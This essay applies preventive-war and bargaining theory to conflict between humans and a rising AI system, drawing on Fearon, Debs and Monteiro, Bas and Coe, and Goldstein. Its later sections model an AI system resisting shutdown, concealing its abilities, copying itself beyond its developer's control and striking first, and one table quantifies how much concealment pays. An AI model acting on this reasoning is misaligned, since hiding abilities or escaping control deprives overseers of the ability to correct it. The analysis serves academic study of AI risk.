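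Chadefaux's main historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States was building a navy that would overtake Britain's, and relations between the two countries were worse than people now tend to remember. The treaty limited the fleets of five powers and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. A later example is the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, Germany and other countries founded in 1951 to put two industries essential to war under a common authority. The authority could fine a member for breaking the rules but could not force it to comply. He argues that it was still useful because monitoring would give early warning of a breach and show that a lasting one was deliberate.

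He also suspects that such bargains are more common than the record shows, because states often hold back their own growth before anyone protests. That is plausible but hard to test, because preventive wars would be rare either if states quietly avoided dangerous shifts or if most shifts were too small to cause a war.

This solution works only if the limits on power last. A navy cannot quickly replace a scrapped battleship, but an AI system that gave up computing power would have conceded very little if it could regain it in an afternoon. Humans would need to verify the limit, detect any breach and respond before it changed the odds much.

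A state cannot surrender knowledge or experience the way it can surrender ships. Chadefaux considers this a smaller problem than it looks, because immaterial capabilities depend on material ones. He suggests writing power as *M*<sup>a</sup>*I*<sup>1−a</sup>, where *M* is material capabilities and *I* is immaterial ones, so that a cut in *M* can offset any level of *I*. For an AI system, *M* could be computing power and *I* the quality of its algorithms. If the two carried equal weight, each doubling in the quality of the algorithms would require halving the computing power to keep the system's power constant. A fixed cap on computing power would therefore not be enough for long if algorithms kept improving.

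Chadefaux identifies several ways in which bargaining over power can fail:

- Some capabilities are all-or-nothing, such as a state's first nuclear weapon, so the rising party can only concede too much or too little.
- The same resource may provide both benefits and power. A country may refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and an AI system's computing power likewise does useful work as well as making it stronger.
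- A concession to one party weakens the rising party against everyone else. A state that limits its AI programme to reassure one rival may fall behind another.
- A new leadership may abandon limits that the old one accepted. With an AI system, retraining or replacement by a successor could have a similar effect.

When resources provide both benefits and power, a difference in patience can also cause war. A declining party wants a large concession now because it expects to lose strength. A patient rising party can make that concession, since growth will later improve its position, but an impatient one will not give up much now for later gains. Fearon's 1996 model rules this out by assuming that both sides discount the future equally, and Chadefaux shows that the model's peaceful result can fail without that assumption. Nobody knows what discount rate would describe an AI system, if any would,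 so it is unclear how much this exception matters for the main case.

### Slowing the rise by repeated interference

The declining party can also slow its rival's rise without the rival's consent. Political scientists use "hassling" to mean limited, repeated interference that stops short of war, such as sabotage or small raids. Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, presents such operations as a way for states to avoid a preventive war, though many academics have regarded them as destabilising. As Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, summarise his result, a declining power can resolve the commitment problem by using low-level conflict to slow the shift in power.

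For an AI system, the closest equivalent is restricting it repeatedly without shutting it down. Operators might cap the computing power for each round of training, or suspend the system's access to certain tools whenever its abilities grew faster than planned.

As a rough illustration, suppose such interference stretched the five-year rise in the worked example to 20 years. By waiting, humans could then get up to 16.3 years of pie, minus whatever they used on the interference, instead of at most 12.2. Fighting at the start would get them 14. They could therefore use about 18 percent of each year's pie on interference for 20 years and still do as well as by fighting at the start. This assumes the best possible terms for humans afterwards, so the share worth using would probably be smaller.

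Interference does not rely on any promise by the system, but it has to keep working as the system gets stronger, and every developer has to apply it, or growth will move to those who do not. The system must also prefer tolerating interference to fighting. In the example it does, even if it receives nothing while it waits. After ten years its chance of winning is 0.4, and a fight would be worth 4 years of pie to it. Waiting another ten years, when it could secure 10 years of pie, is worth about 6. If the system expected humans to keep slowing it after that, waiting would be worth less and it might fight earlier.

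*Hassling as Money Burning* offers a different explanation of why low-level conflict might keep the peace. If this conflict would continue even after a major war, the winner would gain less, and the declining power would have less reason to start one. This could hold even if the shift in power does not slow down. Liu and Wen apply similar reasoning to trade. In their model, a rising state can enlarge the market it disputes with a declining state by removing its trade barriers. It may keep the barriers because a larger market would give the declining state more to gain from a preventive trade war.

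This kind of peace requires that the barriers greatly reduce the value of future trade and that the rising state would rather accept the loss than fight. The barriers must also largely survive a conflict, because a winner that could remove them afterwards would gain the full value of the trade. Liu and Wen illustrate the model with trade between the United States and China, which grew quickly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and turned into a trade war in 2018. The sequence fits the model, but many other things changed over those 17 years, so one case cannot show that removing the barriers caused the conflict.

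Humans and an AI system could do the equivalent by forgoing some of the gains from cooperation, so that there was less to fight over. This seems a weaker option for humans than slowing the system down, because they would give up part of the system's work without improving their odds in any later dispute. It also would not remove any motive to shut the system down that came from fear of losing what they already had.

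### What the declining party is left with

In all of these models, peace means only that neither party does better by fighting, so the declining party may still do badly. After the 20-year rise in the worked example, the system's power is 0.7 and humans keep between 0.1 and 0.5 of each year's pie, depending on who sets the terms. Of the 16.3 years of pie that make waiting attractive, 12.6 come from the first 20 years. The calculation can favour accommodation largely because, at a discount rate of 0.05, a year of pie 20 years away is worth only 0.37 of one today. People who will live under the later terms might reasonably object to that discount.

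A stable division can also be very unequal. In a defence-dominant version of Fearon's 1996 model, each extra percent of resources adds half a percentage point to the chance of winning. With the example's costs and discount rate, the party making the offers ends up with about 89 percent of the resources. The other party does not fight for more because its expected gain would not cover its costs. Lower costs of fighting would bring the stable division closer to equal.

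If the system's power keeps rising, humans lose the option of resisting. In the worked example, fighting is worth nothing to humans once the system's chance of prevailing passes 0.8, so they would accept any terms. Fearon likewise concludes that at some point a weak state prefers to give up its sovereignty quietly rather than fight a war it will almost certainly lose.

He finds one source of protection for the weaker party, which is the stronger party's cost of fighting. If the weaker party can take a small share and leave the stronger one to decide whether to fight for it, the stronger one has no reason to fight when the share is no larger than that cost. Humans facing a system certain to win could keep at most 0.2 of the pie, the system's cost of fighting. If that cost were 0.05, they could keep at most 0.05.

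## How hidden growth leads to mistaken or late prevention

In the models discussed so far, both parties know how power will change, and the rising party usually cannot choose to stay weak. Neither assumption fits a party that can decide in secret whether to grow. A state can build an enrichment plant underground, and an AI system might acquire computing power that its operators do not know about. The declining party then has to act on suspicion, so it may attack a party that has done nothing or fail to stop one that has almost finished its buildup.

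### Growth as a secret choice

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power between states come from military investment, which governments choose to make. In their model, party A can grow, and party B would lose from that growth and may not notice it. The game lasts two periods and runs as follows.

1. A decides whether to pay a cost *k* for growth that will take effect in the second period.
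2. If A is growing, B finds out with probability *s*. If A is not growing, B sees nothing. A signal is therefore proof of growth, but silence does not prove its absence.
3. B either attacks or offers A a share of the first pie.
4. If B does not attack, any growth takes effect and A can demand more of the second pie. An attack destroys part of the first pie but cancels the growth, so the parties divide the second pie on the old terms.

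Let *G* be the discounted amount that growth would transfer from B to A in the second period, and *L* the value that an attack would destroy. If *G* is smaller than *L*, B would rather accept the growth than fight, and A can grow openly.

If *G* is larger than *L* and B always detects growth, A knows that B will attack as soon as A starts to grow. A would lose *k* by growing and gain nothing, so it never attempts such a large, visible shift, and B has no reason to attack. The outcome was the reverse in the earlier example, where an AI system's power jumped from 0.1 to 0.7 and humans did better to fight even though both sides knew everything, because the system could not stop its own growth. Here A can choose not to grow, and since B would attack otherwise, restraint is in A's interest and A doesn't need to promise it.

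Detection does not have to be perfect. A still has no reason to grow as long as

*k* ≥ (1 − *s*)*G*.

When detection is worse than that, neither party can settle on a predictable course. If B never attacked without proof, A would always grow, and B would do better to attack without waiting for proof. But if B always attacked, A would gain nothing by growing, and B would be paying to attack a party that had stayed weak. In the equilibrium that Debs and Monteiro derive, A grows with probability *q*, and B stays peaceful with probability *r* when it has seen nothing:

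*q* = *L* / [(1 − *s*)*G* + *sL*] and *r* = *k* / [(1 − *s*)*G*].

The probability *q* can stand for the share of similar parties that are secretly growing when B cannot tell which ones they are, so no party has to choose at random.

The following table gives the results for the illustrative values *G* = 0.5, *L* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.1. The percentages are shares of all cases.

| Chance of detecting growth | A grows | B attacks a growing A | B attacks an A that is not growing | A grows undisturbed |
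|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 32% | 48% | 8% |
| 50% | 57% | 46% | 26% | 11% |
| 70% | 69% | 55% | 10% | 14% |
| 80% or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no detection, B attacks in 80 percent of cases, and three-fifths of those attacks come when A is not growing. As detection improves, B attacks somewhat less often, and its attacks are much more likely to come when A is growing. But A also grows more often, because B is less inclined to attack when it has seen nothing. A stops growing covertly only when detection is good enough that it can no longer expect to profit.

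When B loses less by attacking, A grows less often, but a larger share of B's attacks are mistaken. If *L* falls to 0.1 and B detects half of all growth, A grows in 33 percent of cases instead of 57. B still attacks in 60 percent of the cases where it detects nothing, because that frequency depends on what A stands to gain, not on *L*. The share of attacks that hit A when it was not growing therefore rises from 36 to 60 percent. For humans facing an AI system, *L* is mostly the work they lose by shutting it down. If they could easily replace that work, fewer systems would try to grow in secret, but a larger share of shutdowns would hit systems that had not tried.

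Threatening to shut down an AI system can prevent its growth only if the threat deters whoever decides on that growth. A system that secretly acquired resources would be making that decision itself, if it has goals at all. If its developer decides to train a stronger version, the threat does nothing unless the developer cares about losing the system.

### A known programme with an unknown finishing date

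Often the declining party knows that its rival is trying to grow but not how far it has come. The United States was certain in the late 1940s that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb, and Egypt knew about Israel's nuclear programme in the 1960s. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models this situation with two states, one of which already has a weapon that the other wants. In each period, the second state's attempt to get the weapon succeeds with some probability λ. Both states know λ, but neither can know when the attempt will succeed.

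In the notation used earlier, with costs again measured as shares of the whole stream, B does better to attack if

λ × [δ/(1 − δ)] × [(*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) − (*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>)] > *p*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The right-hand side is what B gives up today by fighting when A would have let it keep the entire pie. The left-hand side is the expected value of blocking a shift next period. If λ = 1, the shift is certain and the condition is the same as Powell's. If the shift is smaller than the total cost of fighting, the left-hand side is negative and B should not attack even when success is imminent.

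In the AI example, the system's power would jump from 0.1 to 0.7, and each side would lose 0.2 of the stream in a conflict. The condition then holds when the chance of the jump is above about 8 percent a year. If the chance is 5 percent a year, humans do better to wait, even though the jump will almost certainly happen eventually.

In practice λ tends to rise as a programme advances, which strengthens the case for attacking. B would like to delay war until just before the programme succeeds, but how well it can do this depends on what it can see. If B could follow every step, it would attack at the last moment, when the programme was certain to succeed. If it sees nothing, it has to spread its estimate of when the programme will succeed over many years, and may never find any single year dangerous enough to justify an attack. Concealment can therefore reduce the incentive to attack even when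 B knows the programme exists.

Suppose the humans in the AI example believe that the jump will come within the next 20 years and that every year is equally likely. The chance of a jump in the first year is 5 percent, so they wait. If no jump comes, the yearly chance reaches 8 percent only after about seven years. There was a 35 percent chance that the jump would happen before then, and in that case they would have missed their window by following the best available policy.

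Bas and Coe think something similar may have happened to the United States. In the late 1940s, American intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet test by about 1953 and thought 1951 or 1952 unlikely, but it took place in August 1949. The agencies knew very little about the Soviet programme and did not know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American one. Some also believed that the United States had cornered the supply of fissile material. The Soviet government delayed the test until it had enough material for more bombs, which shortened the time the United States had to attack after discovering the test.

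Other historians explain American restraint by the military burden of a preventive war or by moral objections to one. Bas and Coe concede that they cannot use their model to decide between these explanations. But they weaken the argument that the United States held back because it was unprepared, since it rebuilt its forces in only two years once it decided to, and a government that expected several more years of nuclear monopoly had little reason to start earlier.

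### How news and silence change the estimate

In the 2012 model, B learns nothing between the start of a programme and its success. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), also by Bas and Coe, divides the programme into two stages. In each period, a programme in the first stage advances to the second with probability ε, and one in the second stage produces a weapon with probability λ. B sometimes learns the true stage and otherwise learns nothing.

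When a known second-stage programme would justify an attack, B attacks as soon as it gets evidence that the programme has reached that stage. It may also attack on suspicion alone if it hears nothing for long enough. Evidence that the programme is still in the first stage resets B's suspicion to zero, which can end a crisis without either side conceding anything.

A lack of news is hard to interpret, because B also notices that A does not yet have a weapon. Bas and Coe give a formula for B's estimate of the probability that the programme has reached the second stage after *i* periods without news. Suppose ε = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, so the second stage is harder than the first. The estimate is 28 percent after one period, 77 percent after five and 94 percent after ten. If λ is 0.5 instead, the estimates are 18, 38 and 42 percent, and they never exceed 43 percent however long B waits. They are lower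 because a programme that had reached an easy second stage would probably have produced a weapon by now.

That inference assumes the finished weapon becomes public immediately, for example through a test explosion. The inference would be much weaker for an AI system that could hide its success as well as its progress.

Speeding up a programme can make it less likely to succeed. A slight rise in λ or ε helps A because B does not change its plans, but a large rise in either usually makes B attack so much sooner that A's chance of getting the weapon falls. Better intelligence also has mixed effects, because B gives a programme more time when it learns that the programme is still at an early stage.

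Bas and Coe report that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most of what happened between the states developing them and their potential attackers. This is useful support for the model, but the data have limits. One test covers only 22 episodes. Bas and Coe count a programme as "nearing success" when the most likely date range in American estimates begins within four years, and they use those estimates even when the potential attacker was not the United States. For several programmes, they had to infer what foreign governments believed.

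Uncertainty about a state's progress affects deals as well as attacks. In later work, Bas and Coe argue that a state is most likely to give up a nuclear programme by agreement when the programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects to be offered one will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. The prospect of a late deal can therefore encourage capability growth.

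### Three errors

A declining party that cannot clearly see its rival's growth can act against growth that is not happening (the error in the fourth column of the table above). The rival may never have intended to grow. The declining party can also discover real growth too late, as the United States did in 1949, or correctly detect a weapons programme but misjudge how far it has progressed. Bas and Coe call a war "mistaken" when the attacker strikes a programme that is still in its first stage. The attacker then fights a war that it could have postponed and might have avoided, even though its rival really was trying to build a weapon.

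Requiring more evidence before acting reduces unnecessary attacks but makes late discovery more likely. In the table's second row, B could rule out mistaken attacks by never acting without proof, but A would then always grow, and would succeed half the time. Evidence that an AI system is growing also does not necessarily show how close it is to a dangerous level. If a system's operators found an unauthorised copy of it, they would know it was growing but not how long they had left.

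### Osirak in 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor, which France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel had watched the Iraqi programme closely since about 1974, and its government believed that Iraq wanted the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq said that the reactor was for research, and the site was subject to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many of the targeted programmes that Fuhrmann covers in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were also officially peaceful and under the agency's safeguards.

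Bas and Coe classify Iraq's programme in 1981 as clearly in the first stage, because the reactor was unfinished, and assume that no potential attacker thought success was near. Under their model, we would expect Israel to wait. The Israeli government said it did not wait because the reactor would soon start operating, and bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This created a deadline for attacking even if an Iraqi bomb was still years away. An AI system could create a similar deadline if it were about to take over work that people could not interrupt without serious harm.

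Whether the strike slowed Iraq down is disputed. Those who think it did can point out that Iraq lost its most direct route to plutonium, that France never rebuilt the reactor, and that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq had no dedicated weapons programme before the strike and started one in secret because of it. She found that the new programme had to rely on uranium enrichment, a slower and technically harder route, but thought Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon by 1991.

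The disagreement is partly about what Iraq would have done with a working reactor while French technicians and international inspectors were present, and no later evidence can settle that. It is clearer that Iraq's effort expanded after 1981, though Iraq was also at war with Iran and had other reasons to want a bomb. Bas and Coe combine the two views in their coding, which implies that Israel's strike delayed the programme without ending it. They treat the strike as having sent Iraq back to the first stage, and they assume that Iraq would have obtained nuclear weapons without the 1991 Gulf War.

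The loss of visibility seems the best-established drawback. Osirak was a large building whose location everyone knew. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered an enrichment effort that foreign intelligence services had largely missed. In the 2012 paper, Bas and Coe leave limited strikes out of their model because they consider them just another form of costly prevention that might have to be repeated. But if a strike drives a programme into hiding, as Osirak suggests it can, the next strike becomes harder. Restrictions on AI could have the same drawback if they moved development from companies that governments can inspect to places they cannot.

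### Iraq in 2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They also stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. American-led forces invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies set up to search for these weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. The group also found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

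The preventive case for the war therefore rested on growth that was not happening, whereas in 1981 there was at least a reactor. The war's supporters also made other arguments for it.

International inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and reported before the invasion that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. In Bas and Coe's model, reliable news of that kind would have reset suspicion. It did not do so in Washington, partly because the discoveries of 1991 had shown that Iraq had hidden a large programme from inspectors. Officials could therefore interpret a lack of evidence as successful concealment. A low value of *s* has the same effect in Debs and Monteiro's model, where finding nothing is only weak evidence that there is no programme when detection is poor.

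In both models a positive signal is always true, but some of the evidence about Iraq in 2002 was false. Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for rockets, but analysts thought they were parts for enrichment centrifuges, and documents about a uranium purchase from Niger turned out to be forgeries. False alarms matter for AI as well, because an operator may mistake an ordinary software fault for an attempt by the AI to escape control.

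A preventive attack can be mistaken because of bad luck as well as bad judgment. A government that correctly puts the chance of hidden growth at 50 percent, and attacks because the stakes justify it, will be wrong half the time without having reasoned badly. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues that in the Iraqi case the estimate itself was too high. He notes that the most important judgments in international politics are also among the most subjective, and that no known method reliably predicts events such as the outbreak of wars. Iraq is good evidence that such errors happen, but a single case can't show how common they are.

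### When hidden growth makes prevention less likely

Debs and Monteiro assume that B knows A might be growing and knows what A would gain from it. A declining party that has never considered that its rival might be growing will not attack. In the illustrative game, B attacks on suspicion only if it believes the chance of hidden growth is at least *L*/*G*, or 40 percent. If it wrongly believes the chance is 10 percent, it attacks only when it has proof. A can then grow every time and succeed whenever B fails to detect it.

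Suspicion can also stay too vague to act on. B may be sure that a rival is working on something without knowing when it will be ready, as in the 20-year example, or how much it will matter. Bas and Coe argue in their 2012 paper that states rarely fight over a technology nobody has seen yet, because most new technologies change the balance of power only modestly and an uninformed state will expect the next one to do the same. Once a state has seen what a weapon can do, it has a much stronger reason to stop others from getting it.

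*Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the assumption that states know how power will shift. Instead, they estimate the shift from past and present capabilities and keep revising the estimate. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where everyone can foresee the shift. If humans had to estimate the growth of AI capabilities in the same way, those who extrapolated from a period of slow growth might lose their chance to act before they saw a reason to.

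Peace that depends on growth staying hidden is good for the declining party only if the growth is harmless or too small to matter. It may also last only until someone discovers the growth. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden nuclear program in 1991, American officials were less willing to treat a lack of evidence as reassuring, even when Iraq had nothing to show. Similarly, catching a single AI system hiding its abilities could reduce trust in clean test results from every other system.

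## What changes when the rising party is an AI system

A state that hides its growth is still a familiar kind of opponent, with leaders, a territory and a record of keeping or breaking agreements. An AI system has none of these, and humans may not even know whether it has goals. *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025, *AI and Society*) is the most direct attempt to apply bargaining theory to such a system. It covers humans facing AI systems, not states facing a rival's AI programme.

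### Which systems the model covers

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, have goals that can conflict with human goals, and can reason strategically, meaning they can predict what other agents will do and plan accordingly.

He expects goals to conflict because developers do not write a system's goals directly. They reward behaviour that approximates what they want, and the system may learn a different goal. For example, an AI trained on a boat-racing game collected more points by circling in a lagoon than by finishing the race. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so systems with very different goals could all have reason to resist human control.

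The limit on power matters most for bargaining. A system much weaker than humans poses little danger, and a much stronger one would lose so little by fighting that it would have no reason to make a deal. Goldstein compares the stronger system to people stepping on ant-hills. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), a law review article he wrote with the law professor Peter Salib, likewise distinguishes low, moderate and high power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system whatever its goals, while a high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Bargaining theory applies to the wide range in between, and the speed of takeoff determines how long a system stays there.

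### Where the power shifts come from

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI systems to grow stronger relative to humans. The first is scaling. A language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as developers use more data and computing power, which gives them a reason to keep spending. The second is emergent capabilities, which appear suddenly as models grow. He cites a 2022 study by Jason Wei and colleagues in which larger models could do tasks that smaller ones could not do at all. The third is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, speeding up their own growth.

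Scaling alone suggests a fairly steady shift in power that both sides can foresee. Recursive self-improvement suggests an accelerating shift, as in the earlier example where a long calm period ends in a shutdown. An emergent capability could cause a sudden jump whose timing nobody can predict. That uncertainty does not remove the motive for prevention. In the earlier example of a jump from 0.1 to 0.7, humans did better to act once the chance of the jump exceeded about 8 percent a year.

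Goldstein suggests that discontinuous shifts in power may be among the most dangerous. He bases this partly on Fearon's 1996 result that continuous shifts can leave room for bargaining, and partly on sudden changes that Jack Levy associates with a higher risk of war, such as the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1904 and the Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955. Levy adds that leaders treat a fast shift as a sign of how far ahead the rival will end up. A fast shift also leaves them less time to find allies, build their own strength or reach a settlement.

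Goldstein's argument is weakest in the step from capability to power. He says only that more capable systems *could* be more likely to prevail in a conflict. He gives good reason to expect capabilities to grow, but much less reason to expect a power shift of any particular size.

### Bargains over self-improvement and the off-switch

Humans and an AI system might also have disputes over the sources of power themselves. Goldstein gives two examples: humans would become relatively weaker by allowing a system to improve itself, and the system would become weaker by accepting an off-switch. Either concession would change the odds in every later dispute, as with the islands that Finland refused to cede to the Soviet Union.

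He concludes that no obvious compromise over self-improvement is possible, because even a limited right to self-improve would shift some power to the AI. That seems too strong, because humans could approve self-improvement one training run at a time, like the small concessions in Fearon's 1996 model. But a run might unexpectedly produce a jump in capability, so approving a small amount of computing power could give the AI a lot of power.

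An off-switch is harder to divide, since a switch that stops nine of a system's ten copies may not stop the system. But the parties can still negotiate some terms, such as who controls the switch and what evidence they need before using it. A system could more readily accept a switch controlled by an independent body than one its developer could use at will, though it would still have no way to stop that body from using the switch.

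Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, especially those relevant to conflict, because the two sides may otherwise disagree about who would win. Scores on multiple-choice tests can't be converted into odds of victory, and there has been no earlier conflict between humans and AI to learn from. Some people may also be certain that humanity would win because they regard AI systems as mere tools. To address the commitment problem, he recommends capping the growth of capabilities and restricting the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. The cap is more important for prevention than better measurement, because two parties that agree exactly about a coming power shift can still have reason to fight.

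### Acting early, concealing or waiting

Most discussion of preventive action starts with the declining party, but an AI system that expects humans to restrict it also has a choice. It can act early, for instance by copying itself to computers that its developer does not control. It can conceal its abilities so that humans see less reason to act. Or it can wait and cooperate, either because it accepts the terms or because it expects to be stronger later. Humans may find it hard to tell these two motives apart, since both produce good behaviour.

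Extending the worked example shows how the speed of growth affects these options. The system's power again rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.7, with the same costs and discount rate. It receives nothing while it waits and can start a conflict at any time. Each year, humans have an 18 percent chance of shutting it down if they can see its abilities, and a 5 percent chance if it conceals them. A shutdown leaves it with nothing. These probabilities are illustrative, like the rest of the example.

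| Length of the rise | Value of waiting, abilities visible (years of pie) | Power at which the visible system does best to fight | Value of waiting, abilities concealed (years of pie) | Lasting share of the pie worth as much as waiting visibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.8 | 0.70 | 9.0 | 39% |
| 5 years | 2.9 | 0.68 | 6.1 | 14% |
| 10 years | 1.2 | 0.44 | 3.7 | 6% |
| 20 years | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 2% |

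Starting an all-out conflict immediately would be worth −2 years of pie to the system, so it has no reason to do so at any speed of growth. If growth is fast, the system does best to wait until it reaches full strength, and concealment adds fairly little because the system needs to survive for only a year. It would also demand a lot in return for giving up the prospect of full strength. Humans do better to act at once than to hand over more than 30 percent of the pie, so a system that held out for 39 percent would bring on the shutdown it was trying to avoid.

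When growth is slow, a system under constant threat of shutdown cannot count on reaching its full strength, so it does best to fight once its power reaches 0.32, even though it would probably lose. But its prospects are so poor that a reliable 2 percent of the pie would be worth more to it than fighting. A small offer is therefore enough to secure an agreement, while threats without any offer could lead the system to act early.

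Concealment adds the most in the five-year case, where it more than doubles the value of waiting. In five years, a system could lose its position, but it could plausibly hide long enough to keep it. The calculation leaves out the risk that humans discover the concealment and respond more harshly, which would make concealment less valuable, particularly over long periods.

### Fear on both sides

A second problem arises if each side knows that the other has reason to act. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe this as a security dilemma, where each side's efforts to protect itself make the other less safe. They argue that humans could stop a hostile system only before it became superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human. Humans would fear that the system was about to overtake them, and the system would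 expect them to try to shut it down. Both might then have an incentive to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

Rendall and colleagues do not model first-strike advantages, but Fearon's account of them supplies most of what a model needs. Suppose the system would win with probability 0.6 if it attacked first and 0.3 if humans did. If conflict again costs each side 0.2 of the total, both sides prefer any deal that gives the system between 0.4 and 0.5 of the total to attacking first. If they agree on 0.45, each side gets 0.05 more by keeping the peace than by attacking a peaceful opponent. But if the other side is going to attack, each side gets 0.15 more by attacking at the same moment than by holding back, assuming the system's chance of winning would then be halfway between 0.3 and 0.6.

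Each side therefore does better to attack if it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that the other will. This is true even if neither side wants a conflict and both think the deal is a good one. Humans' preventive motive can thus give the system a pre-emptive motive, and humans who foresee its attack then have a pre-emptive motive in addition to their preventive one.

Fast growth makes this worse because humans and the AI system face a deadline at about the same time. A reliable off-switch could help if it still worked after the system had acted. The system would then gain little by moving first, and humans would gain little by hurrying, because they could shut it down later. A switch that the system could disable in its first move would have the opposite effect.

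Even after one side has acted, both may want to limit the damage. Goldstein argues that they would struggle because they lack obvious limits that both could respect. States can spare each other's cities or civilians and expect the same in return, but an AI system may have neither, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. A system also could not easily tell whether a new limit on its network access was a modest restriction or the start of a shutdown. Humans could reduce that uncertainty by announcing in advance what they would restrict and why, though this would also give a hostile system time to prepare.

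### Is an AI system a party that can bargain?

Humans build AI systems and can choose not to make them stronger, whereas no state has that kind of control over a rival's growth. If humans acted together, they could stop the power shift before it started and would not need to bargain over its consequences. That possibility is a serious objection to treating a fast power shift as inevitable, but it supports Goldstein's proposed cap more than it undermines his argument. Stopping would still require competing developers to coordinate, and it would become harder to enforce if AI systems did much of the work of building their successors. The bargaining model seems most useful after humans have built a system with some power of its own and before they have agreed on any limit.

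A system may also own nothing to offer, let alone the 3.5 years of pie that would make waiting worthwhile for humans in the one-year example. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a recent essay on deals with AI systems whose goals conflict with their developers', lists three things such a system could still offer: evidence of its own misalignment, useful work, and restraint. For example, it might point out where copies of itself had secretly sabotaged safety research. But these are worth trading for only if humans cannot get them without a deal. A company with complete control over a system already has its work, and a system whose goals nobody suspects has a strong reason not to volunteer evidence.

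A third difficulty is that the AI system that waits may not be the one that holds the later power. A state usually expects to benefit from its own growth, but a company may replace an AI system with a successor that has different goals. The older system would then gain nothing by waiting. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the stronger system shares the older system's goals, the value of waiting in the table's one-year case falls from 7.8 years of pie to about 0.8, the same as a lasting share of 4 percent. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that the older system and its developers might share an interest in keeping a hostile successor from taking over.

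Replacement helps humans less than this suggests. It weakens the present system's reason to wait for more power, but humans will still face a stronger successor that has promised them nothing, so they may have as much reason as before to halt development. If the present system helped to train its successor, it might also try to pass on its goals. The two would then behave more like one long-lived rising party, and the discount would disappear.

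"AI" and "humanity" are not single actors either. Goldstein replies that AI systems would not need a government to fight. He means his analysis to cover a single powerful agent, a swarm of identical ones, or a group of different systems acting under some agreement, and he notes that most wars today are civil wars. This shows that conflict is possible, but a deal also requires someone to make the promise and hold the others to it. Identical copies might manage this more easily than systems with different designs, so he suggests that varied designs could make it harder for AI systems to act together against humans. That variety would also make it harder to reach a settlement with all of them.

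The human side has a similar problem, because an AI company cannot commit its government, let alone future generations, to anything. A government might also forbid a company to negotiate with a system known to be hostile. A system could exploit these divisions. Rendall and colleagues cite a suggestion that it might send copies of its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Rival governments would then have to decide whether to bargain with the system or with each other.

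If a system shares human goals, there is nothing to bargain over and no reason to fear its growth. But Salib and Goldstein note that a system could share the goals of one group of humans and conflict with another group. Humans also may not know whether a particular system shares their goals, so they could shut down one that would have served them well.

The worked example gives a rough idea of how confident humans would have to be that the system's goals conflict with theirs before acting against it. In the one-year case, acting now against a hostile system is worth 14 years of pie to humans, compared with at most 10.5 for waiting. If the system shares their goals, waiting is worth the full 20, and shutting it down is worth 16, assuming it did not resist and humans lost only 4 years' worth of its work. Humans therefore do better to act if the chance of conflicting goals is above about 53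 percent. If a hostile system would dictate the terms after the jump, the threshold falls to about 26 percent, so humans could have reason to shut down a system they thought was probably friendly.

Some systems might not have consistent goals and might pursue different ones when given different instructions. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that limited deals require only that a system behave better when humans offer it something and respond to whether they follow through. This seems right for simple exchanges, but it would not be enough for a promise of lasting restraint, because one copy of the system could make the promise and another, working on a different task, could ignore it.

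### Making promises credible

Salib and Goldstein look for a solution in law. They predict that under present law, humans and AI systems of moderate power will probably face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by attacking, whatever the other did, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. AI companies own their systems and have reason to replace one whose goals only partly match their own. Harsher penalties for bad behaviour would not help much, because a system that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose.

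A legal right not to be shut down would not solve the problem either, in their view. Humans could not credibly promise to honour it as systems became more capable, and the right would benefit one side only at the other's expense. A general peace treaty would fail because there might be nobody left to sue after a serious breach.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A system might provide a cure for a disease in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. Each exchange would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off. Over time, the gains from further trade would become so large that neither side would want to lose them through conflict.

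Their argument relies on repeated dealings encouraging cooperation, but in Tingley's experiments a longer future made conflict more common when power was shifting. Trade has to help here by increasing what both sides would lose in a conflict instead. To make a deal possible in the one-year example, trade would have to add roughly 1.8 years of pie to each side's losses, and the system would still have to value the trade after the jump.

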